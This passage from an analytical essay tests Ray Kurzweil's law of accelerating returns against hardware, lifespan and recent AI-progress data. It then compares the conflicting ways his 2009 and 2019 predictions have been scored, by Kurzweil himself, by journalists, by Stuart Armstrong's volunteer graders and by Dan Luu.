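| iMac Pro with its best graphics chip | 32-bit | 1.1 × 10¹³ | about 1,800-fold |
| Two Titan RTX cards | 32-bit | 3.3 × 10¹³ | about 610-fold |
| Two Titan RTX cards | 16-bit | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | about 77-fold |

The last row is the fairest to Kurzweil, because he was counting neural network operations, which do not need much precision. Even so, the forecast fell short by a factor of 77, a gap that takes a little over six doublings to close. If computing per dollar doubled every year, as Kurzweil thought, the machine would be about six years late. At two years per doubling, it would be more than twelve years late. His lower estimate of the brain's computing power, from 2005, would remove only one of those doublings.

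He did much better with supercomputers. In 2005 he expected them to reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. But builders can reach a target speed by buying more processors, and the K computer had more than 80,000. Its speed is therefore weak evidence of how much computing a fixed sum buys, which is the quantity in Kurzweil's law.

### A year of life every year

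Kurzweil applied the same reasoning to human lifespans. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he wrote that life expectancy had grown by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and was now growing by "almost a half a year every year". He predicted that the gain would exceed one year per year within ten years. He later explained that he meant the years a person has left, not life expectancy at birth. Someone whose remaining years grow by more than one every year gets further from death as time passes.

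The starting figure was too high. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States, and by about 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. Worldwide, it was rising by about 0.3, largely because poorer countries were catching up by preventing early deaths. Such gains are weak evidence of how long the longest-lived people can live. Saving a baby can add 70 or 80 years to a life, while curing an 80-year-old of one disease usually adds only a few, because another is likely to follow.

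Rounding up the yearly gain in life expectancy has a large effect on the date. If the gain doubles every decade, as Kurzweil's rate of progress does, it reaches a full year per year in 2011 when it starts at half a year, in 2018 from 0.3, in 2024 from 0.2, and in 2034 from 0.1. All of these dates assume that the gain was doubling, but since 1950 life expectancy has risen roughly in a straight line, with some slowing. In the United States it went from 76.8 years in 2000 to 78.8 in 2019, or about 0.1 a year. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had put it at over 100 by 2019.

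By 2016 Kurzweil expected the threshold around 2029. His forecast had moved 18 years later in the space of 15 years, so the date was receding faster than time was passing. Revising a date is reasonable if the forecaster has learned from the miss. The lesson here was that lifespans were not growing exponentially, which anyone could have seen by plotting them. Kurzweil plotted many other trends on logarithmic scales, but he based this forecast on a few rounded numbers.

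### AI outruns the curve

Recent measurements show AI improving faster than anything Kurzweil forecast for computer hardware. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. From 2019 to 2025 it had doubled about every seven months. The law of accelerating returns predicts this kind of rise in the growth rate, though part of the rise may come from the choice of tasks. In January, METR (2026) found the trend somewhat sensitive to that choice. Its staff had by then timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated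 the times for the rest.

Prices have changed even faster. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year, or halves about every 3.2 months.

Neither figure extends Kurzweil's graph of calculating machines. He measured how many calculations a dollar buys, while Epoch AI measures what it costs to get the right answers, a cost that also falls when researchers find better training methods. A critic who said in 2005 that chip progress would slow could therefore be right about chips and still be astonished by AI in 2026.

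A third measurement comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts. Using figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

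The sudden change may have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and gained the benefit of two years of research at once. That would look like acceleration on a graph, but it could happen only once. Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that it does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that two broader indices of capability show no such break. METR's researchers hypothesise that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

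Kurzweil's law requires feedback as well as steep growth, and there is now some direct evidence of feedback. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

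Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, doubts the explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and if Anthropic simply adopted the same technique later, its speed-up is not evidence of feedback. The next year or two should help to settle this, because feedback ought to produce further speed-ups and a single new technique should not.

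### One fast field and a law of all technology

Kurzweil claimed that *every* evolutionary process accelerates, including all of technology. No amount of progress in AI can establish that, because AI is only one technology. Lifespans are already a counterexample, and so is passenger flight, since today's airliners are no faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958.

For decades, engineers could make computers both cheaper and faster by shrinking their transistors, because a smaller transistor does the same job as a larger one. Most technologies lack this advantage. A car, for example, has to be big enough to carry people. AI has a similar advantage on tasks where a computer can check the answers, because a model can practise millions of times without waiting for anyone. METR's latest tests suggest that progress is slower on other tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on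 Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations designed by the models useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Quiggin had noticed this unevenness long before. He opens his *Singularity draft review* (2005) by noting that Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him in Australia from its American publisher. His great-grandfather would have waited as long for a book sent by steamship, although Quiggin could download shelves of other books in minutes. A reader pointed out that the obstacle was legal rather than technical, since a local publisher or a licensed download would have got him the book much sooner. If anything, the correction helps Quiggin's case, because contracts and regulations do not speed up exponentially either.

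He took only the Moore's law part of Kurzweil's argument seriously, and he asked what a thousandfold fall in the price of computing would do to an economy. His answer depends on the *elasticity of demand*, which measures how strongly people respond to a lower price. If the elasticity is exactly 1, people buy a thousand times as much computing and spend the same as before. The table shows the results for other values, assuming the elasticity stays constant.

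| Elasticity of demand | Computing bought | Total spending on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | falls to about 3% |
| 0.9 | 500 times as much | falls by half |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 2,000 times as much | doubles |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | rises 32-fold |

Below 1, computing becomes almost free but almost irrelevant to growth, and the economy grows at the pace of everything else. Above 1, a growing share of the economy improves at the speed of computers. Quiggin's example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to about 70% around 1990, once people could send things digitally. A few years of that across the whole economy would make most economic forecasts worthless. He called the value of 1 a knife-edge, because growth continues as before only if the value is very close to it.

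He suggested that the elasticity might stay near 1 because exponentially more computing brings only steady gains in some tasks, such as weather forecasting, a point Thorstad later made about intelligence. He thought the figure in 2005 was a bit above 1. He said the singularity was "still best considered as science fiction", but he would not rule out an economic explosion and thought even a small chance of one was worth planning for.

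The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an explosion in a 2015 paper. Productivity should surge before a singularity as machines replace workers, but *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (2018) reports that he found productivity had been sluggish for a long time and unemployment showed no systematic rise. This was good evidence that the explosion had not begun by then, but much weaker evidence about the future, because an economy just below Quiggin's knife-edge looks much like one just above it until computing makes up a large part of the total.

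Quiggin saw little need to change the review when he posted it again in 2012, and he has reissued it twice since October 2026. The second reissue, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), sets out two possibilities. Superintelligent agents might grow so fast that AI takes over the economy. Or AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others much as they are, in which case investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. Quiggin found the second a little more plausible but thought no one could tell for sure. The second possibility is consistent with everything that astonished Aaronson, whose examples come mostly from mathematics. Which of the two happens depends on whether AI can speed up work that nobody can check by computer, and Kurzweil's curves do not measure that.

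## The predictions for 2009, as scored by Kurzweil and by journalists

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described 2009 in the present tense, and readers began checking his predictions before that year arrived. In 2008, someone on ImmInst, a forum for people who hope to live much longer, compiled a list of the predictions. *Disappointment in the Future*, a blog post, shared the list and commented that "it's not looking good".

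In 2009 Daniel Lyons of Newsweek picked out the prediction that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion operations a second. Kurzweil had said he was a few years out, and Lyons called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong". In a reply that the Foresight Institute reproduced, Kurzweil pointed out that IBM was already building a 20-petaflop machine, Sequoia, due to start work in 2012. At the end of 2010 the world's fastest computer ran at about an eighth of that speed. If speeds double every year, an eightfold gap closes in three years, so a forecast can be far too high and still be only a few years early.

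### From 108 predictions to 147

In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, a blogger who seems to have admired Kurzweil, listed seven predictions for 2009 that appeared to have failed. He thought Kurzweil would benefit from admitting he was wrong about some of them. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when the book had made 108. He sent a tally of all 108 and promised a full analysis. That analysis, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), was about 150 pages long and counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book.

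| Kurzweil's grade | Tally of January 2010 | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| About ten years off | 2 | not used |
| Wrong | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |
| Entirely or essentially correct | 102 (94.4%) | 127 (86.4%) |

The total depends on how the scorer divides the book's prose into separate predictions. In one sentence, Kurzweil predicts that people will mainly use portable computers, and that these will be much lighter and thinner than the notebooks of ten years earlier. He counts this as two predictions in his review and marks both correct. Splitting a sentence raises the score whenever the extra prediction is an easy one.

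A blogger following the dispute complained in The Bean Stalk's *Kurzweil Part 2* (2011) that Kurzweil had inflated the number of predictions until hardly anyone could check them all. The blogger preferred a list of 12 that Kurzweil had set apart in the book itself, and thought most of those were wrong. This sample is reasonable because Kurzweil chose it himself. But 12 predictions are too few for a reliable percentage, and an author may well set apart the boldest ones.

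Kurzweil's complaint about selection is valid but limited. Even if all seven of Anissimov's examples had failed and Kurzweil had counted them all as successes, correcting them would have lowered his score only from 94.4% to 88%. The examples are more useful as a test of how he scored himself. If he gave himself credit for predictions that had plainly failed, he may have been just as generous with the others.

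### Rennie's dilemma

John Rennie, who edited Scientific American from 1994 to 2009, examined that scoring in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, the cover article of the December 2010 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He had the January tally but not the full review, which Kurzweil had not yet released.

Rennie began with Kurzweil's claim, in a February 2005 TED talk, that "by 2010 computers will disappear". They would be small enough to embed in clothing and surroundings, and would write images directly onto the retina. Taken literally, this was false. Rennie also considered a kinder interpretation, in which phones and tablets take over many of a desktop computer's jobs. But Microsoft had released pocket and tablet versions of Windows by 2001, and the Treo and BlackBerry smartphones came out in 2002, so some of the audience probably already had such a device in their pockets.

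Rennie argued that such a prediction is false if read strictly, and was true before Kurzweil made it if read loosely. All that remained, he thought, was a forecast that portable gadgets would improve and that more people would buy them, which he wrote "would not win any prizes for sagacity". That is a little harsh. Few people owned a smartphone in 2005, and it would have been useful to predict that most people soon would, but Kurzweil gave no such figure.

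The book's predictions about wearable computers raise the same problem. Kurzweil had written that people typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked in a "body LAN", or local area network. Rennie was willing to count music players and credit cards with chips as computers, but he still doubted that many people carried a dozen, or connected much more than a phone and an earpiece. In the full review, Kurzweil rated the prediction "essentially correct". He got close to a dozen by imagining someone at a desk and counting the printer and the separate processors inside each device.

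He also marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. Some of his examples fit, including a running shoe with a microprocessor in its sole, but few people owned one. Others were jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets, but a gadget carried in a pocket is not embedded in the clothing.

Kurzweil had also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use. He told Anissimov that "many if not most semiconductors fabricated today are in fact 3D chips". Rennie replied by citing a 2008 market survey, which projected that such chips would have about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. In his full review, Kurzweil narrowed the claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices, but maintained that the prediction was not false. He also quoted a forecast that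 one type of stacked chip would reach 6% of the whole market by 2015, which is hard to reconcile with common use in 2009. Rennie expected the chips to become widespread within a few years, and most flash memory is now built in vertical layers.

Kurzweil had a better defence of his prediction about display glasses. He had predicted that there would be computer displays that project images directly onto the eyes, and he pointed out that he had not said they would be common. Some American soldiers were using such displays, and NEC and Brother were developing models in Japan. The prediction was true as written, but it was already true when he wrote it, because researchers had built such displays in the early 1990s.

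The prediction about telephones that translate speech does contain the word "commonly". Kurzweil acknowledged that nobody could buy one as of June 2009. Apps went on sale later that year, and one called Jibbigo became the most popular iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there. He admitted that people could argue about how common their use was, but said that "commonly used" did not mean ubiquitous. The Bean Stalk answered that Apple was advertising more than 300,000 apps, and that the existence of an app does not make its use routine. The critics are right about this prediction, because an app that had been on sale for a couple of months could not have made translated phone calls common in 2009.

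Rennie noticed that Kurzweil's standards changed from one prediction to another. Kurzweil had asked reviewers to avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words, yet he defended his prediction about display glasses by its exact wording. The clearest example, which Rennie did not discuss, is the prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard. In a 2009 defence that Gizmodo quoted, Kurzweil said that every portable computer had a keyboard when he made the prediction, while most portable computers of 2009, such as music players, cameras, phones and game players, did not. He counted only laptops for the 1990s but almost any gadget with a chip for 2009. If he had counted only laptops both times, the prediction would have been false in 2009. Counting gadgets both times would have made it true already in the 1990s, because of the Game Boy and the mobile phone, whose keypad he did not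 count as a keyboard.

Greg Fish made a related complaint in *the tech prophet’s visions get graded by ieee* (2010), a post on his blog World of Weird Things. He objected that Kurzweil treated ordinary business software, which people write and keep adjusting by hand, as an early form of artificial intelligence.

The dilemma does not apply to every prediction. Kurzweil predicted that individuals would mainly use portable computers at a time when desktops dominated the market. In the third quarter of 2008, laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million. The prediction was clear, was not yet true when he made it and had come true by 2009. The same is true of his prediction that small personal computers would mostly have electronic memory with no moving parts. Rennie wrote that most of the predictions had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable",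 but he discussed too few of them to show that.

He also wrote that Kurzweil "got a lot right", knew a great deal about technologies in development and was very good on trends, particularly in the near term. But he objected that Kurzweil often combined sound statements with others that were slightly off, as if describing the world "through a fish-eye lens". For instance, Kurzweil correctly predicted that computers would play a larger role in the classroom of 2009. But he also predicted that pupils would talk to machines weighing less than a pound, and that software would do most of the teaching while teachers looked after motivation and well-being.

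### The internet forecast of 1990

Kurzweil's admirers often begin with an older prediction. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he wrote that by early in the 21st century people would have portable computers with wireless connections that would be "gateways to international networks of libraries, data bases, and information services". Only about 2 million people had internet access in 1990, and well over 100 million had it by 2000.

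Rennie replied that to imagine such a society in 1990, "You just needed to be French." In 1981 the French government had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals for Minitel, an online service. By 1987 people in France were using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and exchange messages with strangers. In the United States, about 40 commercial services had 750,000 customers, some of whom paid as much as $12 a minute. Novelists and film-makers had been imagining networked societies for years. Gizmodo added that many American colleges and some high schools were already on the internet in the late 1980s.

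This shows that the idea was not original, which is all Rennie claimed. But one of his sources, a 1987 *New York Times* article, strengthens Kurzweil's case. It reported that the vision of Americans reading news and paying bills on home computers "has proved illusory", and quoted an industry expert who said that everyone was waiting for a breakthrough. Kurzweil was therefore right on a question that informed people still disputed. He also expected the connection to be portable and wireless, whereas a Minitel terminal sat on a table and was plugged into the phone line.

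The same book predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Rennie's article leaves this out, although it is one of Kurzweil's clearest successes, with a date and a result that need no interpretation.

### The word "foolproof"

Kurzweil's objection to Rennie's article began with the word "foolproof" and made much of it. Rennie had never used the word. An editor had inserted it by mistake after Rennie checked the edited text, and on 30 December 2010 IEEE Spectrum added a note saying so and expressing regret. Kurzweil was entitled to object, because he had never claimed to be foolproof. But the article's case about chips, glasses and telephones does not depend on the word.

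In the full review, Kurzweil replied more broadly, accusing some critics of "selection bias", or choosing his failures and ignoring his successes. One of them had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones, leaving out almost all of the 127 that Kurzweil considered right. This is a good argument against anyone who calculates a success rate from such a list. It is much weaker against Rennie, who did not offer a rate and was questioning how Kurzweil had scored particular predictions.

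Kurzweil also accused critics of not knowing how far technology had come. He had some justification, because wearable displays and translation apps existed. But in several cases he showed only that a product existed, when his prediction was about how many people would use it.

### Knapp's twelve predictions

In March 2012 Forbes writer Alex Knapp examined 12 of the predictions for 2009 and called them "mostly inaccurate" in a headline. Kurzweil asked to respond, and Knapp published the reply in full. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) reproduced much of it. Kurzweil called the headline "blatantly inaccurate", cited his 127 successes out of 147, and defended several of the 12.

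The book had predicted that people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Knapp wrote that this was "not even close". Kurzweil had rated it "partially correct", and he accused Knapp of thinking only of formal documents when people were dictating text messages and speaking to Siri. "Text is text," he wrote. But the prediction was about the majority of text, and people typed billions of text messages with their thumbs, so counting text messages makes the prediction harder to defend.

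Kurzweil also predicted that human musicians would routinely jam with cybernetic ones. Knapp found some impressive accompaniment software but still marked this wrong. Kurzweil had marked it correct, and in his reply he mentioned Guitar Hero, a video game in which players press coloured buttons in time with a recorded song. The game was hugely popular, but the recording does not respond musically to the player the way a partner in a jam session would.

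Kurzweil did better on medicine. He had predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease, and Knapp marked this wrong because he took bioengineering to mean gene therapy. Kurzweil correctly answered that the term covers much more, including cancer drugs that target particular genetic changes, which were already prolonging lives. But he went too far when he wrote that stem cells could now "fix" a heart damaged by a heart attack, since doctors were still testing those treatments. Rennie had also noticed Kurzweil hedging about cancer. In one chapter of the book, an imaginary interviewer from the future tells Kurzweil that new drugs have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer, and he replies that he was not willing to predict that. The exchange allowed him to take credit if the drugs succeeded while denying that he had predicted it if they failed.

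Kurzweil had predicted that advances in computing would keep the economy expanding, and that prices would be falling outside the computer industry. Knapp called this "wrong in every way", in a comment that The New Atlantis picked out as a favourite. He pointed to the collapse of the technology bubble and a decade of stagnation, and argued that better computing may have made possible the financial products behind the crash of 2008. "Stagnation" is too strong, because the American economy was about a fifth larger in 2009 than in 1999. But neither half of the prediction came true, because the economy had gone through two recessions and consumer prices had risen by nearly 30%.

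Kurzweil's prediction about self-driving cars was one of the three he marked wrong. He argued that it was not entirely wrong, because Google's cars had driven more than 200,000 miles in California and four driverless vans had completed a 13,000-kilometre journey from Italy to China. He also said that people in the late 1990s had thought such cars "crazy and centuries away". He kept the grade because the technology was still experimental. If he had judged his prediction about translating telephones by the same standard, he would have marked it wrong too.

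### How the 86% travelled

In his reply to Knapp, Kurzweil referred readers to a "detailed and carefully researched" report on his predictions. The New Atlantis advised scepticism because he did not mention that he had written the report. Five years later, he told Fortune (2017) that 86% of his predictions were correct and that an online search for how they had fared would find a 150-page paper, again without saying whose it was.

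He also said that 78% were correct "exactly to the year", but the review does not show this. It marks a prediction as entirely correct if it was true by the end of 2009, so one that came true in 2003 and was still true in 2009 would qualify.

Others stretched the figure further. The programmer Dan Luu quotes Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, as saying that 115 of the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s had proved correct. But the 147 are only one book's predictions for 2009, and the same book also contains forecasts for 2019, 2029 and 2099. Diamandis had an interest in Kurzweil's record, since Singularity University's appeal depended a good deal on Kurzweil's reputation, and in 2010 it was charging $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies.

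### Late arrivals and easy predictions

Kurzweil gave himself some leeway on dates. The book makes its forecasts at ten-year intervals, so he thought that a prediction for 2009 which came true in 2010 or 2011 was "essentially correct". He took a similar view of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. He would lose the money if a machine first passed in 2033, but he thought that would still vindicate his vision of the future. When he wrote the review, the 12 predictions he called essentially correct had not yet come true. He counted them as successes because he thought they were likely to come true within the next year or two.

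Without this leeway, Kurzweil's score falls only from 86% to 78%, less than one might expect from the argument about it. He and his critics otherwise disagree about what the predictions mean and whether they were true in 2009.

Several of the failed predictions would count as correct if they were given much more time. Phones now translate speech, people routinely dictate messages, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Kurzweil was a better guide to whether these things were possible than those who thought them centuries away, but an investor who relied on his dates would have done badly. Kurzweil often says that he began to study trends because inventions fail when their timing is wrong. Rennie pointed out that a company that had believed Kurzweil about self-driving cars would have launched its product far too early.

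A fair verdict also has to consider how hard each prediction was. Kurzweil defended his record by asking readers to remember how primitive the technology of the late 1990s was, as Adi Robertson reported in *Ray kurzweil claims 2009 predictions mostly inarguably accurate*. Hindsight does make successful forecasts look obvious. The Bean Stalk dismissed as "humdrum" the prediction that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second in 2009, saying that everyone expected computers to get faster. But Kurzweil had said how much faster. By his own figures, $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000, and doubling every two years would have brought that to less than 60 billion by 2009. A graphics card costing about $200 had passed a trillion in 2008, so the prediction was bold and right, at least for the kind of calculation that graphics cards do well. The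 blogger's other example, that cables were disappearing in favour of wireless connections, was much easier to foresee.

Separating the two kinds properly would have required asking other experts in 1999 how likely they thought each prediction was. Without such a record, a comparison with another forecaster is useful. The futurist Andy Hines, who called Kurzweil's results "essentially sound", had reviewed forecasts for 2025 that he and his colleagues made in the 1990s. He marked 66% of them correct and 22% essentially correct, a total of 88%. The two men scored different predictions, so the similar totals may be a coincidence, but both were assessing their own forecasts.

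## Why scores of one forecaster run from 7% to 86%

Kurzweil graded his own predictions, and journalists graded the ones that interested them. A success rate is trustworthy only if the graders neither wrote the predictions nor chose which ones to check. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to find such graders.

In an initial trial run, Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, picked ten at random and graded them himself. As he recalled in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), five were at least partly true, four were at least partly false and he could not classify the last. Ten is a small sample, but he calculated that if every success rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, these results left only about a 1% chance that the real rate was 86%, Kurzweil's own figure, or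 higher.

Another LessWrong reader graded the same ten paragraphs before looking at Armstrong's verdicts, and thought only one or two had come true. Armstrong had accepted a paragraph if most of it was right, while the reader required every part to be right. This surprised Armstrong, who had worried that he was being too strict.

### Nine volunteers and 172 statements

For the full exercise, Armstrong divided the chapter into 172 short statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit's futurology forum to grade them. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine of them graded statements. Each worked through the list in a different random order, looking things up online when necessary. Olivia Schaefer graded all 172, and the least active volunteer graded ten.

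Armstrong published his instructions to volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*. A statement counted as true if it had come true in the United States by 2011. He allowed two years beyond 2009 because he thought Kurzweil had squeezed many predictions into a ten-year format. Volunteers had to decide what a word like "routinely" would have meant to someone reading the book in 1999, and they were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. The test was whether a person who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it. Armstrong also told volunteers to ignore how obvious a statement was, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true.

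The volunteers made 531 judgements. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, gave the full breakdown:

| Verdict | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

Armstrong reported the volunteers' judgements as 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight, so that the busiest did not dominate, changed the figures by about one percentage point. But 531 judgements cover the list only about three times, so the verdict on any single statement may depend on two or three people.

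Malo Bourgon organised a separate test on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for their work. About five people made 204 judgements, which were much harsher, with 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side. Armstrong and colleagues gave this result less weight because the volunteers chose which statements to grade, but that probably mattered little, since together they covered all but one. A more likely cause of the harsher scores is that Youtopia left out the instruction, given to Armstrong's volunteers, to judge each statement without regard to its neighbours. Without it, a grader might mark down a true remark because it belonged to a false prediction.

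Both groups could find out whose predictions they were grading. Armstrong wrote in *Checking Kurzweil's track record*, his appeal for volunteers, that the predictions were too famous for him to find many people who understood technology but did not know them. Several readers disagreed. One suggested hiring graders through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and discarding the answers of anyone who knew Kurzweil's work. Their concern was reasonable, since one person who offered to grade ten statements admitted to finding *The Singularity Is Near* "utterly, comprehensively wrongheaded" and to expecting few of the predictions to have come true.

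Another LessWrong reader had proposed a way to measure the graders' bias towards agreeing with a statement, but Armstrong did not use it. Half the graders would see a statement such as "this technology is ubiquitous", and the other half would see "this technology is not ubiquitous". If 60% of each group agreed, the total would be 120%, and the extra 20 points would come from that bias.

### The predictions for 2019

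In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. 34 people made 3,078 judgements, and 24 of them graded every statement. The results were much worse for Kurzweil. Holden Karnofsky (2022) summarised them in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*: 52% of the judgements rated a statement flatly false, and judgements on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one.

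The assessors agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they judged false. These statements describe virtual reality good enough to replace physical presence. Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images sent straight to the eyes, and that people could be fooled about whether a visitor was really in the room. He also predicted that an artificial environment that people could feel all over their bodies would be widely available and fully convincing. People would use it for medical examinations and sex, and would often prefer it even when a human partner was nearby.

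The assessors rated the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue as the most accurate. Second was the prediction that people would try to protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases somewhere stored practically everything they did. Armstrong defended both predictions as far from certain in 1999, when many people expected utopian changes. The privacy prediction is more impressive because it is more detailed, though Americans had already argued about encryption for much of the 1990s.

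The same 3,078 judgements can produce very different scores:

| Method of counting | Score for 2019 |
|---|---|
| Share of judgements that were "true" or "weakly true" | about 24% |
| Share of judgements that were "true" | 12% |
| Share of statements whose average verdict was closest to "true" | 3% |

Luu calculated the 3% and argued that the other two figures do not measure how many predictions came true. Suppose ten people grade ten statements, and each statement gets one vote for true and nine for false. A tenth of the votes are for true, but the group rejected every statement. Luu is right, and it is a mistake to quote 12% or 24% as the share of predictions that came true.

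Averaging lets a few dissenters pull a statement away from either end of the scale. On Armstrong's scale, 1 is true and 5 is false. If 29 of 34 people call a statement true and five call it false, the average is about 1.6, which is closer to "weakly true" than to "true". Averaging reduces the number of clear failures as well as clear successes. Only 32 of the 105 statements (30%) had an average verdict of "false", although more than half of the individual verdicts were "false". Quoting the 3% is fair only alongside that 30% and the other two-thirds of the statements, which fell in between.

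Luu also complained that volunteers had skipped statements as they pleased. This is a serious weakness of the 2013 data but a minor one of the 2020 data, for which the assessors made 86% of the possible judgements. Leaving out the four people whose answers had gaps did not noticeably change the results.

### Luu's 7%

Luu's best-known figure, 7%, comes from a different set of predictions. Peter Diamandis had cited a list on Wikipedia to support the 86% claim, which also gave Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)* its title. Luu found an archived copy of that list and graded it. Of the 59 items that seemed definite enough to grade, four were right. If three borderline items also counted, the score would be seven out of 62, or 11%.

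The list is a poor match for the claim it was supposed to support. Wikipedia's editors summarised predictions from several books, and about 40 of the items are for 2019 while only about 15 are for 2009, the only year Kurzweil's 86% covers. Some of the gap between the two figures therefore comes from the difference in years, since Armstrong's volunteers also found the 2019 predictions much less accurate.

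Luu's rules account for much of the rest. He read every item literally, and an item with several parts was right only if all of them were. Four of his verdicts show how this worked:

| Prediction | Verdict | Luu's reason |
|---|---|---|
| People use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books (2009) | Wrong | Only the book-sized ones were in use |
| A $1,000 computer performs a trillion calculations a second (2009) | Not graded | Technically true, but peak speed is a poor measure |
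| Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use (2019) | Wrong | Both had to be in wide use |
| Translating machines are much better, and people routinely use them in conversation (2019) | Right | Translation had improved, though Luu thought the prediction almost meaningless |

The verdict on Kurzweil's prediction about neural nets and genetic algorithms is the hardest to defend, because he got no credit for being right about neural nets, the more important half. By 2019 neural nets were widespread and had become the main method of AI research, while genetic algorithms, which improve a program by mimicking natural selection, had done much less well. A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed the whole statement.

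Some of Kurzweil's admirers excuse his failures by saying that his predictions were bold. Luu answered that boldness is an excuse only if some of the successes were bold too, and those on the Wikipedia list were mostly dull. They included continued economic growth without a global collapse, and the wide use of cochlear implants, which doctors were already fitting in 1999. The objection is fair, but the successes were dull partly because Luu's rule required every detail of a prediction to be right. Bold predictions tend to contain more details than cautious ones, so they are more likely to fail under that rule.

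### Cutting prose into predictions

The number of predictions in the 2009 chapter depends on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil counted 108 and later 147, while Armstrong counted 63 paragraphs and later 172 statements.

Two consecutive statements on Armstrong's list show how much a score depends on how the text is divided into predictions. The first is "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel," and the second is "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." Nobody built the intelligent roads, which would have guided cars automatically, and local roads stayed conventional. Kurzweil scores 50% if these statements count as two predictions, but 0% if they count as one that requires both parts to be true.

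A volunteer who had marked the first statement false and the second true questioned whether the second deserved a point. Another reader replied that "A, though B" asserts both A and B, so each should count. A third thought the remark about local roads only clarified the prediction about intelligent ones and added almost no information. The third reader has the better argument, because all roads were conventional in 1999 and Kurzweil mentioned local roads only to limit his claim about the new ones. Knowing that local roads would stay the same would not have been useful to anyone.

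But always requiring every part to be right is too harsh. Suppose that each part of a prediction has a 42% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that a prediction with three parts is entirely true is

0.42 × 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 0.07

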